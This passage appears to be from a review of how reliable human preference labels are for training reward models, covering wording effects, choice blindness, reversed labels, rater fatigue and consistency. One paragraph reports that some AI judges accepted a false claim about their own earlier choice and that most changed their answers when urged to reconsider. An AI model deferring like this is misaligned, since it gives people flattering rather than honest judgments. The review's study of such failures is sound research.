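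### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for all these results, that people weren't paying attention. They say inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that the inconsistencies varied with content and wording, which purely random carelessness wouldn't explain.

This argument rules out raters who never pay attention, but not those whose attention varies. A person may read a reply about abortion carefully but skim a greeting because it contains little to judge. In that case, inattention would also vary with content. Reading times and comprehension questions on the inconsistent items would help distinguish between the explanations.

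Another objection is that statistical models can already handle unreliable answers. A developer could add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater's noise or each item's ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that a single noise term would treat an answer with no information about the rater's values the same as one that is informative under a particular wording. They also argue that ordinary noise models don't predict that inconsistency will go along with lower harm scores.

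The objection has some force, because a model could include a term for that tendency. But it can learn the right correction only from suitable data. If each rater answers once under one wording, a real preference for B looks the same as one the wording created. Repeated questions and randomised versions of the request let a better model distinguish the two.

### Swapped choices that raters don't notice

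In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice is misreported to them. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some choices, they saw the selected reply alone on a new page and were asked why they had picked it. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu secretly showed them the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people did not object to any of their four swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

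The written reasons show more than the 91% does.

| What the written reason showed | Share of swapped choices |
|---|---|
| The participant said that this wasn't their choice | 9.0% |
| The reason matched the reply they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The reason matched the reply they had rejected | 21.0% |
| The reason was too vague to match either | 35.5% |

One participant chose a reply explaining that Lucifer's link with the "morning star" came from Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet. But in about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They may have remembered what they liked without noticing that the text was different.

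Failing to notice a swap doesn't mean the original choice was arbitrary. Participants could no longer see both replies, and they may have forgotten which details came from which reply. Some may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a technical fault. Language models coded the answers and counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so. In a later questionnaire, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation.

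Wu argues that silent awareness makes no difference to training, because a platform records only the label. In ordinary annotation, however, the platform records the original click and nobody swaps it, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. Testing whether the original choices were stable would have required showing the same pairs again, which the paper leaves to future work.

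The experiment shows that written reasons can be a poor guide to why someone made a choice. It also shows that asking "You chose reply B. Is that correct?" is a weak check. Showing both replies again without revealing the earlier answer is a better one.

Using AI judges would not remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models, all released by 2025, that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu correctly stated the models' choices but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

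### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much damage wrong labels cause by training reward models on Anthropic's preference data with a random share of the labels reversed. For a small model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. For a larger model, this took about 33%. Accuracy on new pairs fell much less.

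| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs on which the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Randomly reversing labels shrinks the score gap between replies, as flipping them for privacy does, but the better-liked reply still tends to score higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Accuracy measures only which reply scores higher, so it misses much of the change. The last column would be easier to interpret if Wu had also reported how many verdicts change after retraining the model on the same clean labels.

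Wu tested how the reversed labels would affect a model's replies by generating 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected replies. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected replies improved on a random one, and with 50% reversed they were no better. However, the scoring model was trained on the same data as the models being tested, so the test measures how far those models diverged from it rather than how good the replies were.

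The damaged models also gave their picks higher scores when they had more replies to choose from. This is bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any eight among them. A rising reward score is therefore no evidence that the replies are improving.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu takes this as a warning about close calls, where raters are least certain. But an unsure rater would get some close calls right, and the experiment reversed every label in the group, so it better models a request that pushes all the close calls in one direction.

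A wording effect can be harder to detect than random errors. If a request makes raters prefer long replies, the held-back test labels will contain the same preference, and the reward model could score well because it has learned the bias. A developer who has run a split-ballot experiment can train the model on answers to one version of the request and test it on answers to the other. If the model is less accurate on those answers than on new answers to the original version, it has probably learned something specific to the original request.

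### Raters who change as they work

Raters may answer the same request differently as they get tired or upset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain, for instance after reading many prompts about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. One of their five predictions is that this preference will grow with exposure to distressing material, but they have no data from raters yet.

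The paper's arithmetic shows why such an effect wouldn't average out. If 20% of answers come from people in this state, and the state makes them 15 points more likely to prefer a comforting reply, overall support for that reply rises by 3 points however many people answer. Shared working conditions would also make raters' answers less independent. If answers had a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 raters, 1,000 raters would provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

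A developer with timestamps and rater codes can look for changes in raters' answers within a session or after a run of distressing prompts. It should first randomise the order of the prompts, because if distressing prompts usually come late in the day, it can't separate their effect from ordinary tiredness.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

A request can pass every test of consistency even when the raters are wrong. If every rater believes the false legal deadline in the reply to the tenant, they will pick that reply both times they see it, whether it appears on the left or the right, and under both wordings. The developer can catch the mistake only by asking someone who knows the law or by including an item whose correct answer is already known.

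Collecting more ratings doesn't show which version of a request better measures what people want. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare chatbot replies containing advertisements, once with the advertising labelled and once without. When the researchers repeatedly split the ratings from each version into random halves, the preferences in the two halves correlated at about 0.97 for both versions. The average result is therefore reproducible under each version, but the correlation can't show which version is the better measure, because both halves always answered the same one.

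Consistency can be especially misleading with AI raters. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a model repeated its own annotations of research papers more consistently than people repeated theirs, but warns that the model may have been reproducing the same bias each time.

Individual raters can also give consistent answers while reading the question differently from one another. In the study of similar replies, people's repeated ratings barely changed, yet they agreed with one another much less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Some raters may have compared the main conclusions of the replies and others every detail, but the agreement figures alone can't confirm this.

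Raters may also agree on what is worse but disagree about how bad it is. The four raters in *DisaBench* (2026) ranked categories of harm to disabled people almost identically, but their median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience of disability. If a developer treated every score of 3 or more as "harmful", whether a prompt counted as harmful would depend heavily on who rated it.

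Whether to correct such a difference depends on its cause. If one rater thinks 3 means "mildly harmful" and another thinks it means "unacceptable", the developer can describe each point on the scale. If the raters understand the scale the same way but one has personally experienced the harm, that rater's higher score may reflect knowledge the others lack.

Interviewing raters is the most direct way to find out whether the request changed their answers. The developer can ask a rater to explain the question in their own words, then say what would have to change for them to choose the other reply. People can invent reasons for a choice, so it helps to test the explanation on a new pair of replies. A rater who says that "helpful" means "informative" should choose an informative but cold reply over a kind but uninformative one. If they choose the kind one, either they have misdescribed how they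 judge or they use the word differently from case to case.
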